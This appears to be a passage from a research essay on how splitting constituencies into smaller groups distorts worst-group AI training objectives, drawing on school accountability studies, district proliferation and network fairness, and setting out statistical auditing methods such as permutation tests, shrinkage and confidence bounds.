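Suppose constituency A has one member at 0 and nine at 1, constituency B has six at 0 and four at 1, and the objective uses average distances. The largest share of any group at 0 is B's 60%, and the largest share at 1 is A's 90%, so the facility goes to 1. If B lists five of its members at 0 as a separate group, 100% of that group is at 0, which exceeds A's 90% at 1, so the facility goes to 0 instead. B's average distance falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and A's rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The four members of B who live at 1 lose, as do most members of A.

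With total distances and equal weights, splitting can instead hurt the constituency that splits. Suppose A has six people at 0 and B has ten at 1. If B stays one group, it outnumbers A, and the facility goes to 1. If B splits into two groups of five, A outnumbers each of them, and the facility goes to 0. So an auditor needs to know whether a group's score is an average or a total before deciding whether a constituency has reason to split or merge.

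### Copies of answers and copies of people

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) addresses duplicated answers, so it is not a direct defense against duplicated constituencies. Under standard training on people's choices, adding a near-duplicate answer, such as one that differs from another by a single synonym, can noticeably change the rewards. The paper's method keeps the rewards stable by giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others.

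The concern is practical because developers generate many of the answers with language models. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) points out that it is easy to copy a response, or even a whole model, and change it slightly.

Procaccia and colleagues draw an annotator at random for each comparison of answers, and their algorithm receives no information about who the annotators are. Suppose constituencies A and B are the same size, and everyone in A prefers one answer while everyone in B prefers another. Each answer then wins half of the comparisons. If B doubles its size by inventing members, its answer wins two thirds of them. The answers are no more alike than before, so reweighting them can't correct the result.

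Berriaud proposes that similar benchmark tasks share weight. The proposal treats each task as a voter, so it could in principle apply to groups. Elections normally require equal treatment of voters, but Berriaud drops that requirement because tasks have no claim to it. Groups of people do, so a developer would have to explain why two communities should count for less because they want the same things. The method also needs a measure of distance between groups. Fifty identical districts with 50 raters each would seem to differ in their estimated losses, so they would often not count as copies under a distance based on those estimates. Sharing weight would also have no effect under pure maximin, which ignores weights.

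## Checking the record of schools, fiscal transfers and computer networks

For decades, US states have ranked schools using results from small numbers of pupils, and some have judged each school by its worst-performing subgroup. Some national governments have let the number of local districts grow, and the internet has long divided its capacity among connections instead of users. These practices have lasted long enough for researchers to measure some of their consequences, though none involves training an AI system.

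### Small schools at both ends of the rankings

The clearest evidence of distortion by chance comes from North Carolina. From 1997, the state honored the 25 schools whose pupils had gained most on state tests since the previous spring. In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures*, Kane and Staiger (2002) looked at 840 elementary schools over the first four years of awards. Of the smallest tenth of schools, 27.7% reached the top 25 at least once, 23 times the rate among the largest tenth.

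Average gains did not differ significantly by school size, but their variance was more than four times as large among the smallest schools as among the largest. The state also sent assistance teams to the schools with the poorest results, and all but one of the elementary schools that got a team were among the smallest 40%. The very smallest schools would have received even more teams if the state had not required a school's shortfall to be statistically significant before sending one.

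Kane and Staiger note that a large school could improve its chance of an award by splitting into smaller units, but would also be more likely to be assigned an assistance team. Under a worst-case training objective, splitting has no such downside, because the constituency gets priority if one of its groups looks worst and loses nothing if another looks unusually well served.

How much of a ranking is luck depends on what the ranking measures. Kane and Staiger estimated this by correlating each school's results across years. For average fourth-grade math scores, the correlation was 0.77 between results one year apart, and it fell by about 10% with each further year. If lasting differences between schools fade at that rate, fading alone would give a correlation of about 0.90 between results one year apart. The 0.13 difference is the share of the variance that doesn't persist at all. It comes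 from the particular pupils tested or from one-off events, such as a dog barking outside during the test.

| Fourth-grade math measure | Variance that doesn't persist, smallest fifth of schools | Largest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 27% | 13% |
| Average gain by the same pupils over a year | 56% | 34% |
| Change in the average from one year's class to the next | over 80% | over 60% |

Differences between schools' average scores were therefore mostly real, even among small schools, although much of the lasting difference may reflect the families a school serves. Changes in a school's average were mostly noise. The same is likely to hold for an AI developer who measures each version of a system on a new sample of users. A list of the groups with the highest losses may be fairly reliable even when a list of the groups whose losses rose most since the last version is not.

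People are also quick to find causes for random variation. In 1999, Provincetown's test scores improved the most in Massachusetts, but only 22 pupils there had taken the test. The *Boston Globe* described at length how the town had changed its teaching.

### Schools that had to succeed with every subgroup

California gave money to schools that improved enough from one year to the next, but only if every "numerically significant" subgroup also improved enough. A subgroup counted if it had more than 30 pupils and made up at least 15% of the school, or if it had more than 100 pupils. The eight possible subgroups were seven racial or ethnic groups and one group of poorer pupils.

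In a second paper, *Racial Subgroup Rules in School Accountability Systems* (2002), Kane and Staiger compare this to making a school flip a coin for each subgroup and rewarding it only if every coin comes up heads. Among the smallest fifth of elementary schools, 82% of those with one subgroup won an award, compared with 47% of those with four or more, even though the schools with four or more had improved slightly more, by 36.0 points on the state's index against 33.4. Four independent flips, each with an 82% chance of heads, would all come up heads 45% of the time. That this is so close to 47% is partly luck, since the subgroups overlap and some schools had more than four, but it suggests that chance could account for most of the gap.

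Another comparison supports this. In schools with white, African American and Latino subgroups, the three groups met their targets 83%, 87% and 90% of the time, respectively. All three met them in 69% of these schools, compared with an expected 65% if their results had been independent and 83% if they had risen and fallen together. In 11% of these schools, only white pupils missed the target, so the rule was not mainly detecting neglect of minorities.

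Kane and Staiger estimate that the rule reduced awards to the schools of African American and Latino pupils, whom it was meant to help, by $3 to $6 per pupil, or more than $6 million a year. It also gave districts a reason to segregate. A district with four small, evenly mixed schools could nearly double each one's chance of an award by putting each ethnic group in its own school. A regulator who required an AI system to pass a test for every listed group would put systems with more listed groups at the same disadvantage.

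The problem also arises when results are split by subject and year instead of by groups of people. Early versions of the No Child Left Behind Act, the 2001 law that extended test-based accountability to every state, required schools to improve in both reading and math every year. Between 1994 and 1999, the share of North Carolina pupils proficient in math rose from 55% to 70%, but fewer than 2% of the state's schools improved in both subjects five years in a row. Congress rewrote the requirement after an early analysis found that almost every school in the country would fail it.

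The mechanism was different in Texas, where a school needed 90% of its pupils to be proficient, both overall and in each subgroup, to earn the top rating. In schools with 300 to 2,000 pupils, a subgroup counted once it made up 10% of the school. Among such schools with no separate African American subgroup, Kane and Staiger found that 42% earned the top rating where 9% of pupils were Latino, but fewer than 20% did where 10% were.

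Chance probably explains only part of that drop. Latino pupils in Texas had lower average proficiency, which the overall average hid in schools just below the threshold. Counting them separately lowered a school's worst result, as dividing a group whose members differ lowers a minimum. Some schools may have responded by avoiding having a subgroup counted. Kane and Staiger found signs that unusually many Texas schools had a share of African American pupils just under 10%, which could mean that schools were reclassifying pupils or keeping some of them away on test day. They found no such pattern for Latino pupils in Texas or for either group in California, so this is weak evidence of manipulation, though anyone judged by a worst-group score does have an incentive to have fewer groups.

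### Whether the extra attention helped

A rule that picks out subgroups partly by luck could still be worthwhile if it made schools serve those pupils better. Kane and Staiger looked for a jump in scores at the size where a subgroup starts to count, and found none for Latino pupils in Texas or for African American and Latino pupils in California. *Does NCLB Improve the Achievement of Students With Disabilities?* made the same comparison for pupils with disabilities in California and also found no effect.

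These comparisons can miss a real benefit, because schools on either side of a threshold may face similar pressure. Texas schools near the threshold might not know until after the test whether a subgroup would count. This objection is weaker for Kane and Staiger's California results, since schools there knew in the fall which subgroups had been large enough the previous spring.

In *Shining a Light or Fumbling in the Dark?*, Lauen and Gaddis instead followed 1.7 million North Carolina pupils from 2000 to 2008 and compared results within the same schools as the threat of subgroup sanctions varied. They found that the sanctions raised test scores. I take the two kinds of study together to show that pressure on behalf of a subgroup can work, but that crossing a size threshold adds little.

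In AI training the link is more direct, because the optimizer changes the model in proportion to the weights. The school results are therefore a poor guide to how strongly a model will respond to a group's priority. They are more relevant when priority means a team of people has to fix something.

Schools singled out for help are a closer parallel to a group that gets priority in training. The Every Student Succeeds Act, which replaced No Child Left Behind in 2015, requires states to identify schools with low-performing subgroups for extra support. REL Mid-Atlantic's *Stabilizing Subgroup Proficiency Results to Improve the Identification of Low-Performing Schools* (2023), a study of Pennsylvania data by a federally funded research center, warns that the schools identified may be unlucky rather than truly low performing. Rosendahl's *Stabilizing School Performance Indicators in New Jersey*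 (2025) found that reducing random error in proficiency and growth scores substantially changed the lists of schools chosen for support, so random error had evidently affected where some of the help went.

### The pupils whom minimum sizes left out

No Child Left Behind let states ignore a subgroup too small to give "statistically reliable information", and left each state to set the minimum size, subject to federal approval. By 2006, Louisiana counted any subgroup with at least 10 pupils. California required 50 pupils who also made up 15% of those tested, or 100 pupils regardless of their share.

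That year the Associated Press combined these minimums with enrollment figures for every school. As Olson and Jacobson (2006) reported in *Analysis Finds Minority NCLB Scores Widely Excluded*, it estimated that about 1.9 million pupils did not count toward any racial or ethnic subgroup at their school. The shares were very unequal:

- under 2% of white pupils
- about 10% of Black and Hispanic pupils
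- more than a third of Asian pupils
- nearly half of American Indian pupils

State officials objected that these pupils still counted toward the school's overall result, and that many also counted in another category, such as English learners, or in their district's results. FairTest's *Are Students Not Counted?* called the story a "fake controversy" and complained that some later articles had reduced it to the claim that the pupils weren't counted at all. The officials were right, but being counted in the overall average does little to protect a small group, because the average can look good while the group does badly. That is why the law had subgroups.

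Pupils with disabilities also often went uncounted as a separate group. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Study of School Accountability for Students with Disabilities*, using data from 44 states and the District of Columbia, found that only 35% of public schools were accountable for this subgroup in 2009–10. Those schools had 59% of the pupils with disabilities, so about four in ten attended a school that wasn't accountable for them as a subgroup. In a 2011 survey covering 12 states, elementary schools accountable for the subgroup were 15.8 percentage points more likely than those that had never been accountable for it to report moving such pupils into regular classrooms. The survey can't show that accountability caused the difference, since schools with more pupils with disabilities may differ in other ways.

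A minimum size can also make a school look successful. The Center for Assessment modeled several states' rules in *Effect of Minimum Cell Sizes and Confidence Interval Sizes for Special Education Subgroups* and found cases where the special education subgroup met its target only because it was too small to count.

Small changes to the minimum subgroup size affect many pupils. All4Ed's *Ensuring Every Student Matters* (2018) reports that when Ohio lowered its minimum from 30 pupils to 15, the number of schools accountable for Latino pupils rose from 436 to 902, and another 20,000 pupils with disabilities entered the accountability system. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Illuminating School Performance Measures* reports that lowering Pennsylvania's minimum from 20 to 10 would add at least one subgroup at 61% of schools and include 43% more multiracial pupils.

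Statistics can't settle what the minimum group size should be, because raising it reduces false alarms but hides more real problems. *Complicating "Statistical Soundness"* (Garver and Hodge, 2025) treats the choice as subjective and studies how states justify it in their official plans. States may soon differ even more. In June 2026, Indiana became the first state to get federal permission to change how it rates schools for federal accountability (Education Week, 2026).

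For AI training, the unequal exclusion matters more than the totals. Even if applied uniformly, a minimum of 50 raters would mostly remove people who are rare in the data, and a worst-case objective is largely meant to protect those people.

### New districts in Indonesia and Uganda

If a national fund pays every district the same sum, a district that divides in two nearly doubles what its people receive. In Indonesia, the number of local governments had barely changed for decades. *Unity in diversity?* (Fitrani, Hofman and Kaiser, 2005) reports that it then rose from 292 before the country decentralized in 2001 to 434 in 2003, with most of the increase outside Java.

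Suppose a fund gave every district an equal share, and 142 of the 292 districts had each split in two while the other 150 stayed whole. The share of the money going to people in those 142 districts would have risen from 49% to 65%, even if none of them had become poorer. The same arithmetic applies when an objective gives every group equal weight.

It is much less clear whether a fixed payment caused the splits. Fitrani and colleagues found that a district's likelihood of splitting depended on how scattered its people were, how politically and ethnically diverse it was, its natural resources, and the scope for "bureaucratic rent seeking", meaning officials' chances to profit from new posts and budgets. Rent seeking comes closest to the fixed-payment incentive, but a new government also brings jobs, contracts and local power, which would be attractive even without a fixed grant. A resource-rich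 region may also want to split so that it shares the revenue with fewer people.

The other two factors suggest explanations that have little to do with money. People who live far from the district capital may want offices nearby. *Proliferation of Local Governments in Indonesia* argues that the state used new districts to accommodate local elites and keep ethnic conflict from breaking up the country.

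The number of districts in Uganda more than tripled, from 38 in 1991 to more than 130 by 2020, according to the International Growth Centre. The official reason was to bring government closer to citizens. Singiza and de Visser, in *Chewing more than one can swallow*, argue that the new districts were also meant to accommodate the country's diverse identities and cultures.

Someone has to request such a split, and someone has to approve it. Grossman and Lewis (2014), in *Administrative Unit Proliferation*, argue that new units appear where the interests of the national executive coincide with those of citizens and elites in marginalized areas. They criticize earlier studies for using a unit of analysis that understated the importance of local actors. *Local Governance and the Recentralization of Political Power in African States* explains that new units can win the executive votes in marginalized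 areas, where they are popular, and that foreign donors often cover part of the cost.

An auditor of an AI objective can use both parts of this account. A developer's approval of a new group is poor evidence that the group has distinct needs, because a developer who controls the list of groups may have its own reasons to grant the request, such as pleasing a customer or avoiding bad publicity. But the people asking for the group may be badly served. In Uganda the demand came largely from places that were already marginalized, like the dissenting district that wanted answers in its own language.

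The comparison doesn't extend to maximin. Every district receives a fixed grant whether or not it is poor, so splitting a district into identical copies is enough to gain money, whereas the same split gains nothing under maximin with known utilities.

### Sharing a network among flows

Computer networks show the problem more clearly, because users can create new units with almost no effort. When several connections, or "flows", share a congested link, the standard internet protocol gives each a roughly equal rate if conditions are otherwise similar. If two users share the link and one opens nine flows while the other opens one, the first gets about 90% of the capacity.

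Bob Briscoe, a network researcher, attacked this arrangement in *Flow Rate Fairness: Dismantling a Religion* (2007). He argued that fairness is owed to people or organizations, and that equal flow rates don't produce it because anyone can open more flows or keep them running longer. He proposed holding each user responsible for the congestion their traffic causes others. Under that rule, a user would gain nothing by dividing the same traffic among more flows.

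Sally Floyd and Mark Allman defended a rough version of flow fairness in *Comments on the Usefulness of Simple Best-Effort Traffic* (2008). They argued that ordinary traffic, with no special pricing or guarantees, is useful and worth keeping, and that roughly equal rates for flows on the same path are a reasonable goal for it. They saw more elaborate schemes as additions to this service, not replacements. So the disagreement was partly about whether a crude rule that works without knowing who owns each flow is better than a fairer one that needs more mechanisms.

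The network example also qualifies the claim that maximin is immune to copying. On a single link, maximin over flows would choose equal rates, because they make the slowest flow as fast as possible. A user still gains by opening more flows, since each one carries its own data and the user receives the sum. In AI training, by contrast, a constituency's welfare is usually an average over its people, and 50 identical groups served by one model don't receive 50 times the benefit.

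Some decisions in AI development do resemble the network case, however. If a developer pays for 1,000 new ratings from every group, or assigns one engineer to each, a constituency listed as 50 groups gets 50 times as many ratings or engineers as one listed as a single group. Briscoe's remedy would be to set the budget by constituency. An internet provider can do this fairly easily because it knows which customer each flow belongs to, but a developer first has to decide which groups share an interest.

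### Direct evidence from AI systems

Chance distortion has already appeared in Subasi and Chudziak's audit of a TikTok classifier, and in the simulations by Lum and colleagues.

Evidence about deliberate splitting is more indirect. Sagawa and colleagues chose their 64 finer groups themselves, so no constituency was trying to gain from them. The collectives that Ben-Dov and colleagues studied altered data rather than redrawing a list of groups. Kleine Buening and colleagues' proof about lying assumes a fixed set of labelers.

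None of these works documents people dividing a constituency to steer a real training run. The argument that they could do so rests on the calculations and on the incentives seen in other institutions, and neither shows how often it happens, if it happens at all. An auditor couldn't detect a deliberate split from the finished model, and would need dated versions of the group list, along with a record of who asked for each change and whether they had already seen the ratings.

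## Testing and correcting a small group's estimated loss

A dated record of the group list shows who asked for a group, but not whether the people in it are badly off. An auditor can investigate that in four steps, in this order:

1. Record every group's size and standard error.
2. Shuffle the group labels, keeping the sizes fixed, to see how bad the worst group looks by chance.
3. Measure the worst-looking group again on fresh data.
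4. Collect more data wherever it could change the answer.

The examples use the earlier survey, where constituency A is one group of 2,500 raters and constituency B is 50 groups of 50. In the basic case, everyone's true loss is 20%, but the highest estimated loss among B's groups is about 33% by chance.

### Recording sizes and standard errors

A group's size should be measured by its number of independent observations, which may be far smaller than its number of rows. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* reanalyzes a test of five speech-recognition systems on 4,282 audio clips from only 105 speakers. If every clip is treated as independent, the data seem to show that the effect of race depends on gender. Averaging each speaker's clips first removes that evidence, but the separate differences by race and by gender remain.

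A standard error computed only from a small group's own data is unreliable. The paper estimates the spread between individuals, σ, from all groups together and gives each group a standard error of σ/√n. In tests on hospital data, intervals built this way contained the true value about as often as they should, while intervals built from each group's own data contained it too rarely. In the basic case, pooling gives a standard error of 5.7 points for each of B's groups and 0.8 points for A. Pooling is less accurate for groups far from the average, because yes/no ratings vary more at 35% than at 20%.

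### Shuffling the group labels

Suppose 17 of the 50 raters in B's worst-looking group say "unhelpful", a loss of 34%. To find out how often chance alone would produce a result this bad, the auditor does the following:

1. Deal all 5,000 ratings out to the groups at random, keeping every group's size the same.
2. Write down the highest estimated loss in any group.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
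4. Calculate the share of shuffles in which the highest loss was at least 34%.

About half of the shuffles match a worst group at 34%, so that figure is no evidence that any group is worse off than the rest. The worst group would have to reach 40% for fewer than one shuffle in 20 to match it.

The second step has to use the highest loss in any group. *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024) tests one demographic group at a time, shuffling the labels 5,000 times and comparing that group's acceptance rate with the overall rate. This works for a group the auditor chose in advance, but it is misleading if the auditor picked the group because it looked worst. Only about 1.4% of shuffles would give that group a loss of 34% or more, but any of the other 49 groups could have come out worst instead. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) deals with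 this by repeating its whole search for the highest-scoring subgroup on every shuffled dataset. This takes a lot of computing time, but it limits the chance of a false alarm anywhere in the search.

The shuffles should also repeat any search by somebody else. If B's representatives tried 20 irrelevant attributes and submitted the one that made B look worst off, a loss of 40% or more would appear in about 60% of shuffles that try all 20. The auditor therefore needs a record of the splits that people tried and discarded.

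When groups differ in size, the one with the highest raw loss is usually small, and a large group with a real problem can go unnoticed. Suppose A's true loss is 25% and B's is still 20%. A's estimate will usually be well below that of B's worst group, but it lies more than four standard errors above the overall average, which chance would almost never produce. So the auditor should run the test twice, once with the highest raw loss, which shows how far noise could mislead the objective, and once with the largest gap in standard errors, which is better at finding real differences. *meval* (2025), a set of statistical tools for comparing a model's performance across subgroups, scales gaps in a similar way. To avoid comparing a subgroup with a group that includes it, *meval* uses only people who differ from the subgroup on every attribute, so women under 25 are compared with people who are neither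 women nor under 25.

*Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (2020) points out that a shuffling test is exact only for testing whether the groups' data have identical distributions. It can therefore detect differences unrelated to fairness, such as a different mix of cases. This is less of a problem when each person gives one yes/no rating, because two groups with the same loss then have the same distribution of ratings. With graded scores, two groups can have the same average but different spreads. If people give several ratings each, the auditor should keep each person's ratings together when shuffling.

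### Measuring the worst-looking group again

Even when a group passes the shuffling test, its estimated loss is probably too high, because the auditor picked it for its high estimate. Estimating the loss again with new raters from the same group removes this bias, since their answers played no part in the choice. *meval* warns against picking the most striking groups and then testing them on the same data, which statisticians call HARKing ("hypothesizing after the results are known").

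The new estimate should leave out the old ratings. If 50 old ratings show a loss of 33% and 50 new ones show 20%, combining them gives 26.5%, which keeps half the original error. If new ratings can't be collected, the auditor can set aside half of every group at the start, though this raises the standard error, to 8 points for an estimate based on 25 people.

The new sample should usually be larger than the old one. If a group's true loss is 20%, there is only about a 3% chance that 16 or more of 50 new raters will say "unhelpful", so an auditor might treat 16 or more as evidence of a real problem. But a group whose true loss is 35% would fall short of 16 about 28% of the time. With 200 new raters and a cutoff of 52, the risk of a false alarm is similar, and the auditor would miss the group with a 35% loss less than 1% of the time.

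Checking the result after every few ratings and stopping as soon as it looks bad makes a false alarm more likely. To prevent this, Cousins fixes the sample size for each check in advance and divides the permitted error probability among the checks. His sample sizes grow by a constant ratio. For example, an auditor could check after 50, 100, 200 and 400 raters, allowing a 1.25% chance of error each time and 5% in total.

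### Deciding where another rating is worth most

Cousins argues that two seemingly fair ways of collecting ratings, equally from every group or in proportion to population, can both waste most of the effort. Suppose two groups have utilities of 1 and 10, and the developer wants to know the minimum. Once the developer knows the second group's utility to within 9 points, that utility can't be below 1, so more samples from that group can't improve the estimate of the minimum.

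Cousins derives a rule for power means of losses that applies when the developer can choose which group to sample next:

value of one more rating from group i ≈ ε_i/(2m_i) × w_i × (L_i/M)^(p−1)

Here ε_i is the margin of error on group i's loss, m_i is the number of ratings collected so far, w_i is the group's weight, L_i is its estimated loss and M is the power mean of all the losses. One more rating narrows the margin of error by about ε_i/(2m_i). The other two factors together are the power mean's sensitivity to the group's loss, derived earlier. If ratings from some groups cost more, the developer should divide the value of each group's next rating by its cost.

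A group with a quarter as many ratings as another has a margin twice as wide, so one more rating from it is worth eight times as much if the groups are otherwise alike. The rule is only a guide because it relies on the estimates the developer is trying to improve, so a badly served group whose estimated loss happens to be low would get too few new ratings. Cousins also gives a fuller version that replaces L_i with L_i + ε_i, which makes it harder to overlook a poorly measured group.

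Splitting also affects this rule. With population weights and equal losses, one more rating from any of B's 50 groups counts for about seven times as much as one from A. If B were a single group, the two ratings would count equally. The rule adds up the margins as if every group's estimate could err in the same direction, although B's errors would mostly cancel in an average. For p near 1, the developer would therefore spend too much on ratings from B. This does less harm than giving B priority in training, since the extra ratings at least make B's estimates more accurate.

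Under a pure worst-case objective, a group whose range lies entirely below the worst-looking group's range is very unlikely to be the worst off, so it needs no more ratings for now.

### What an inconclusive test leaves open

The shuffling test protects against false alarms by requiring strong evidence, but small groups rarely have enough data to provide it. If one of B's groups had a true loss of 35%, its estimated loss would reach the 40% cutoff only about 27% of the time. *meval* describes the same problem with testing every pair of groups. Fifty groups form 1,225 pairs, and correcting for that many tests can hide differences large enough to matter.

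*A structured regression approach* gives a real example with 5,000 hospital patients, divided by race, age and gender into 32 groups. Nearly half of the groups have fewer than 25 people. A model decides which patients get extra care after they leave hospital, and the paper looks for differences between groups in how often the model misses patients who later have to return. The tests found no differences, but the intervals were so wide that the paper treats the data as too sparse to be conclusive, and warns against reading the result as "definitive evidence of equal performance".

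An auditor who wants to conclude that a group is well served has to show that its loss is unlikely to exceed a level that would matter. Suppose 10 of a group's 50 raters say "unhelpful", a rate of 20%, which is also the overall rate. A standard 95% interval for the group's true loss runs from about 11% to 33%, so the group could be much better or worse off than average. The auditor would need about 250 raters with the same 20% rate to lower the top of the interval to 25%.

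This problem mostly affects people who are already at risk. Van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues observe in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) that minorities are more likely to form small groups, where a model is often less reliable and its measured performance is least accurate. Acting only on statistically significant gaps would therefore help minorities last.

### Correcting the measured spread between groups

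An auditor may also want to know how much the groups differ overall, without identifying the worst one. The simplest correction is to subtract the average squared standard error from the measured variance between groups. If the result is negative, Lum and colleagues report zero.

This gives a good single figure, but bootstrapping the corrected variance still gives bad intervals, because redrawing people nearly doubles the noise. If a group of n people has a true accuracy of μ, the variance of its redrawn accuracy is

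μ(1 − μ)/n + (1 − 1/n) × μ(1 − μ)/n

The first term comes from the original sample and the second from the redrawing. Subtracting only one of them leaves nearly half of the noise behind. Lum and colleagues' "double-corrected" method subtracts both:

1. Redraw people with replacement within each group, so that the group sizes stay fixed.
2. Calculate each group's redrawn accuracy, y, and the variance of these accuracies across groups.
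3. Subtract the average over groups of (2 − 1/n) × y(1 − y)/n.
4. Repeat many times, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Simulations tested the method on 5,000 people in 100 groups, with either 50 people in every group or group sizes from 10 to 90. True accuracy was either 80% in every group or spread evenly from 10% to 90%. The table shows how often a 95% interval contained the true variance in 1,000 simulations of each case.

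| Simulated groups | No correction | One correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes, equal accuracy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal sizes, equal accuracy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Equal sizes, unequal accuracy | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal sizes, unequal accuracy | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The correction also changed the conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on the Adult income records, a standard dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, to predict who earned more than $50,000. They compared its true positive rate, the share of high earners it identifies, across five racial groups and eight age groups. The uncorrected intervals for the disparity excluded zero for both race and age, which would have suggested a definite disparity, but the double-corrected intervals included zero.

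The smallest age group, people over 85, made up 0.1% of the test data, or about 15 people, and only the high earners among them counted toward this rate. That is too few people to tell from the corrected result whether a disparity exists. Lum and colleagues warn that a small measured disparity doesn't guarantee a fair system, and that an auditor can't determine from any statistic whether the groups were the right ones to compare.

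### Shrinking a noisy estimate

The corrected variance also shows how far to trust each group's own estimate. Shrinkage pulls a noisy estimate toward the overall average, more strongly the smaller the group, and the method called empirical Bayes uses the data to decide how strongly:

adjusted loss = average + τ²/(τ² + s²) × (estimated loss − average)

Here, s is the group's standard error and τ is the standard deviation of true losses between groups. Suppose the estimates for B's groups have a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Their variance is then 0.0041. Noise accounts for 0.0032 of this, which leaves 0.0009 for true differences between groups, so τ is 3 points. The table shows what happens to a group with an estimated loss of 33% when the average is 20%.

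| Raters in the group | Weight on the group's own estimate | Adjusted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22% | 22.9% |
| 200 | 53% | 26.9% |
| 500 | 74% | 29.6% |
| 2,500 | 93% | 32.1% |

Shrinkage lowers the estimated loss for the group of 50 to about 23%, but the group still ranks worst. The estimates for B's groups all shrink by the same proportion, so their order doesn't change, and A stays at 20%. Under maximin, B's unlucky group therefore still gets all the priority. Shrinkage helps more when the objective depends on the size of the gap. With a power mean of utilities at p = −10, it reduces the pressure per person in this group from about seven times that for someone at 20% to about one and a half times.

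The ranking can change in two situations. If another group has 500 raters and an estimated loss of 25%, its estimate shrinks only to 23.7%, which is higher than the adjusted loss of the group of 50. If the corrected variance is zero or negative, τ is zero and every group gets the same adjusted loss, so none ranks worst. This happens about half the time when the groups' true losses are all equal.

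Shrinkage lowers a high estimate in the same way whether it reflects bad luck or real need. A group of 50 with a true loss of 35% would get an estimate of about 23% on average, almost the same as the group that was merely unlucky. Shrinkage would raise the typical error for this group from 6.7 points to 11.8, while lowering it for a group truly at 20% from 5.7 points to 1.2.

The formula assumes that true losses follow a normal curve around the average. With τ at 3 points, a group with a true loss of 35% would be five standard deviations above the average, which is practically impossible under that assumption. But one neglected district among many similar ones doesn't fit a normal curve. If 49 groups have a true loss of 20% and one has a true loss of 35%, the standard deviation of the true losses is only about 2 points. An auditor who used that figure for τ would shrink the neglected group's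 estimated loss to about 22%.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *MESD*, show how hard it can be to interpret a gap that shrinkage reduces. They measure how stable a model's explanations are for different groups. On one dataset, the smallest group scored 0.65 and the others between 0.72 and 0.75. They attribute the gap to the small sample and shrink it, but later describe it as a disparity that their measure detects. The same group scores lowest under all five training methods they compare, which suggests that some of the gap may be real. But the five comparisons use the same data, so a fresh sample would be better evidence.

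A small group's estimate can also be made more stable by combining its data with a prior guess about plausible rates. In *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (2019), Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which one of six groups made up only 5% of the people. Their Bayesian method drew many plausible rates for each group and calculated the gap between the best and worst groups each time. It had a lower average squared error than a simple smoothed estimate or a bootstrap at every sample size they tried. The bootstrap did badly on small datasets because some of the resampled datasets left out the rare group. They still recommend collecting more representative data and retraining the model where possible.

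### Borrowing from related groups

A small group's estimate can shrink toward the results of groups that share some of its attributes, instead of toward the overall average. For Hispanic women over 80, other women, other Hispanic patients and other people over 80 may be a better guide. Structured regression predicts a group's result from each of these attributes, from background facts such as earlier hospital visits, and from a separate term for the exact combination. A penalty keeps each term at zero unless the data support it. With no penalty, the method returns the raw estimates, and with a very large one it gives every group the same average.

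*A structured regression approach* tested this on 73,988 hospital admissions by repeatedly drawing samples of 5,000 and comparing the estimates with results for the full data. Structured regression and empirical Bayes were much more accurate than raw group averages, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Structured regression tended to be the most accurate for these small groups, and its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones without being overconfident. In the speech-recognition data, it moved the estimated error rate for Black men, which was the highest of any group, toward the average, and moved it further when each speaker counted only once.

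Shrinkage also improves estimates of language models' accuracy. In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) estimated the accuracy of four small models on narrow topics within larger sets of multiple-choice questions. They combined each topic's raw average with a prediction from a regression. The average squared error was about 30% lower than for the raw averages and 20% lower than for the regression alone. Achieving the same 30% reduction with raw averages would take about 43% more questions. The confidence intervals were about 20% narrower, but some of the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only about 90% of the time.

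These gains are averages over many groups, and the groups in the language-model tests are topics, not constituencies. Improving the average doesn't guarantee a better estimate for the worst-off group, as the 35% example shows. Shrinkage can also be unnecessary when groups are large. On one set of written-answer tasks, Fogliato and colleagues' method had a squared error of 0.0016, compared with 0.0010 for the raw averages.

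Van Breugel and colleagues train a generative model on the real test data, have it produce many artificial people in each small group, and test the system on those. For groups defined by two attributes, this reduced the average error in the estimates from 20.29 to 11.90. The artificial people reflect only patterns that the generator learned from everyone in the data, so if a small group has needs that its few real members barely reveal, the artificial members probably won't reveal them either. Van Breugel and colleagues list groups with only a handful of samples among the cases where the method can fail.

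### Choosing between upper and lower bounds

Another option is to rank groups by the upper or lower end of the confidence interval for their loss. Cousins recommends training on the upper end, so that groups with little data get extra protection against overfitting. The C/√n_g adjustment used with group DRO works the same way.

Using upper bounds also rewards splitting, as that adjustment does. With a margin of two standard errors, the upper bound is about 21.6% for A and about 31% for a typical group in B. About nine in ten of B's groups would look worse off than A, although everyone's true loss is the same. Correcting the margins for 50 comparisons makes the problem worse, because it widens them to about 3.1 standard errors. This raises the upper bound to about 37% for a typical group in B, but only to 22.5% for A.

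Ranking groups by the lower bound of their estimated loss penalizes splitting, because a smaller group needs a higher estimate to reach the same bound. But subtracting two standard errors is not enough to cancel the effect of chance. If B's worst group has an estimated loss of 33%, its standard error is about 6.6 points and its lower bound is about 20%. A's lower bound is about 18%, so B's group still ranks worst. One of B's groups would rank worst in about 70% of surveys, compared with almost 100% without the bound.

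Ranking groups by a lower bound corrected for 50 comparisons removes most of the advantage of splitting. The fragment's bound falls to about 12%, while A's falls only to 17.5%, so A ranks worst. One of B's groups would then rank worst in only about 6% of surveys.

| How the auditor ranks the groups | A at 20% | B's fragment at 33% | Ranked worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate | 20% | 33% | Fragment |
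| Shrunk estimate, τ = 3 points | 20% | 23% | Fragment |
| Upper bound, 2 standard errors | 22% | 46% | Fragment |
| Lower bound, 2 standard errors | 18% | 20% | Fragment |
| Lower bound, corrected for 50 comparisons | 17.5% | 12% | A |

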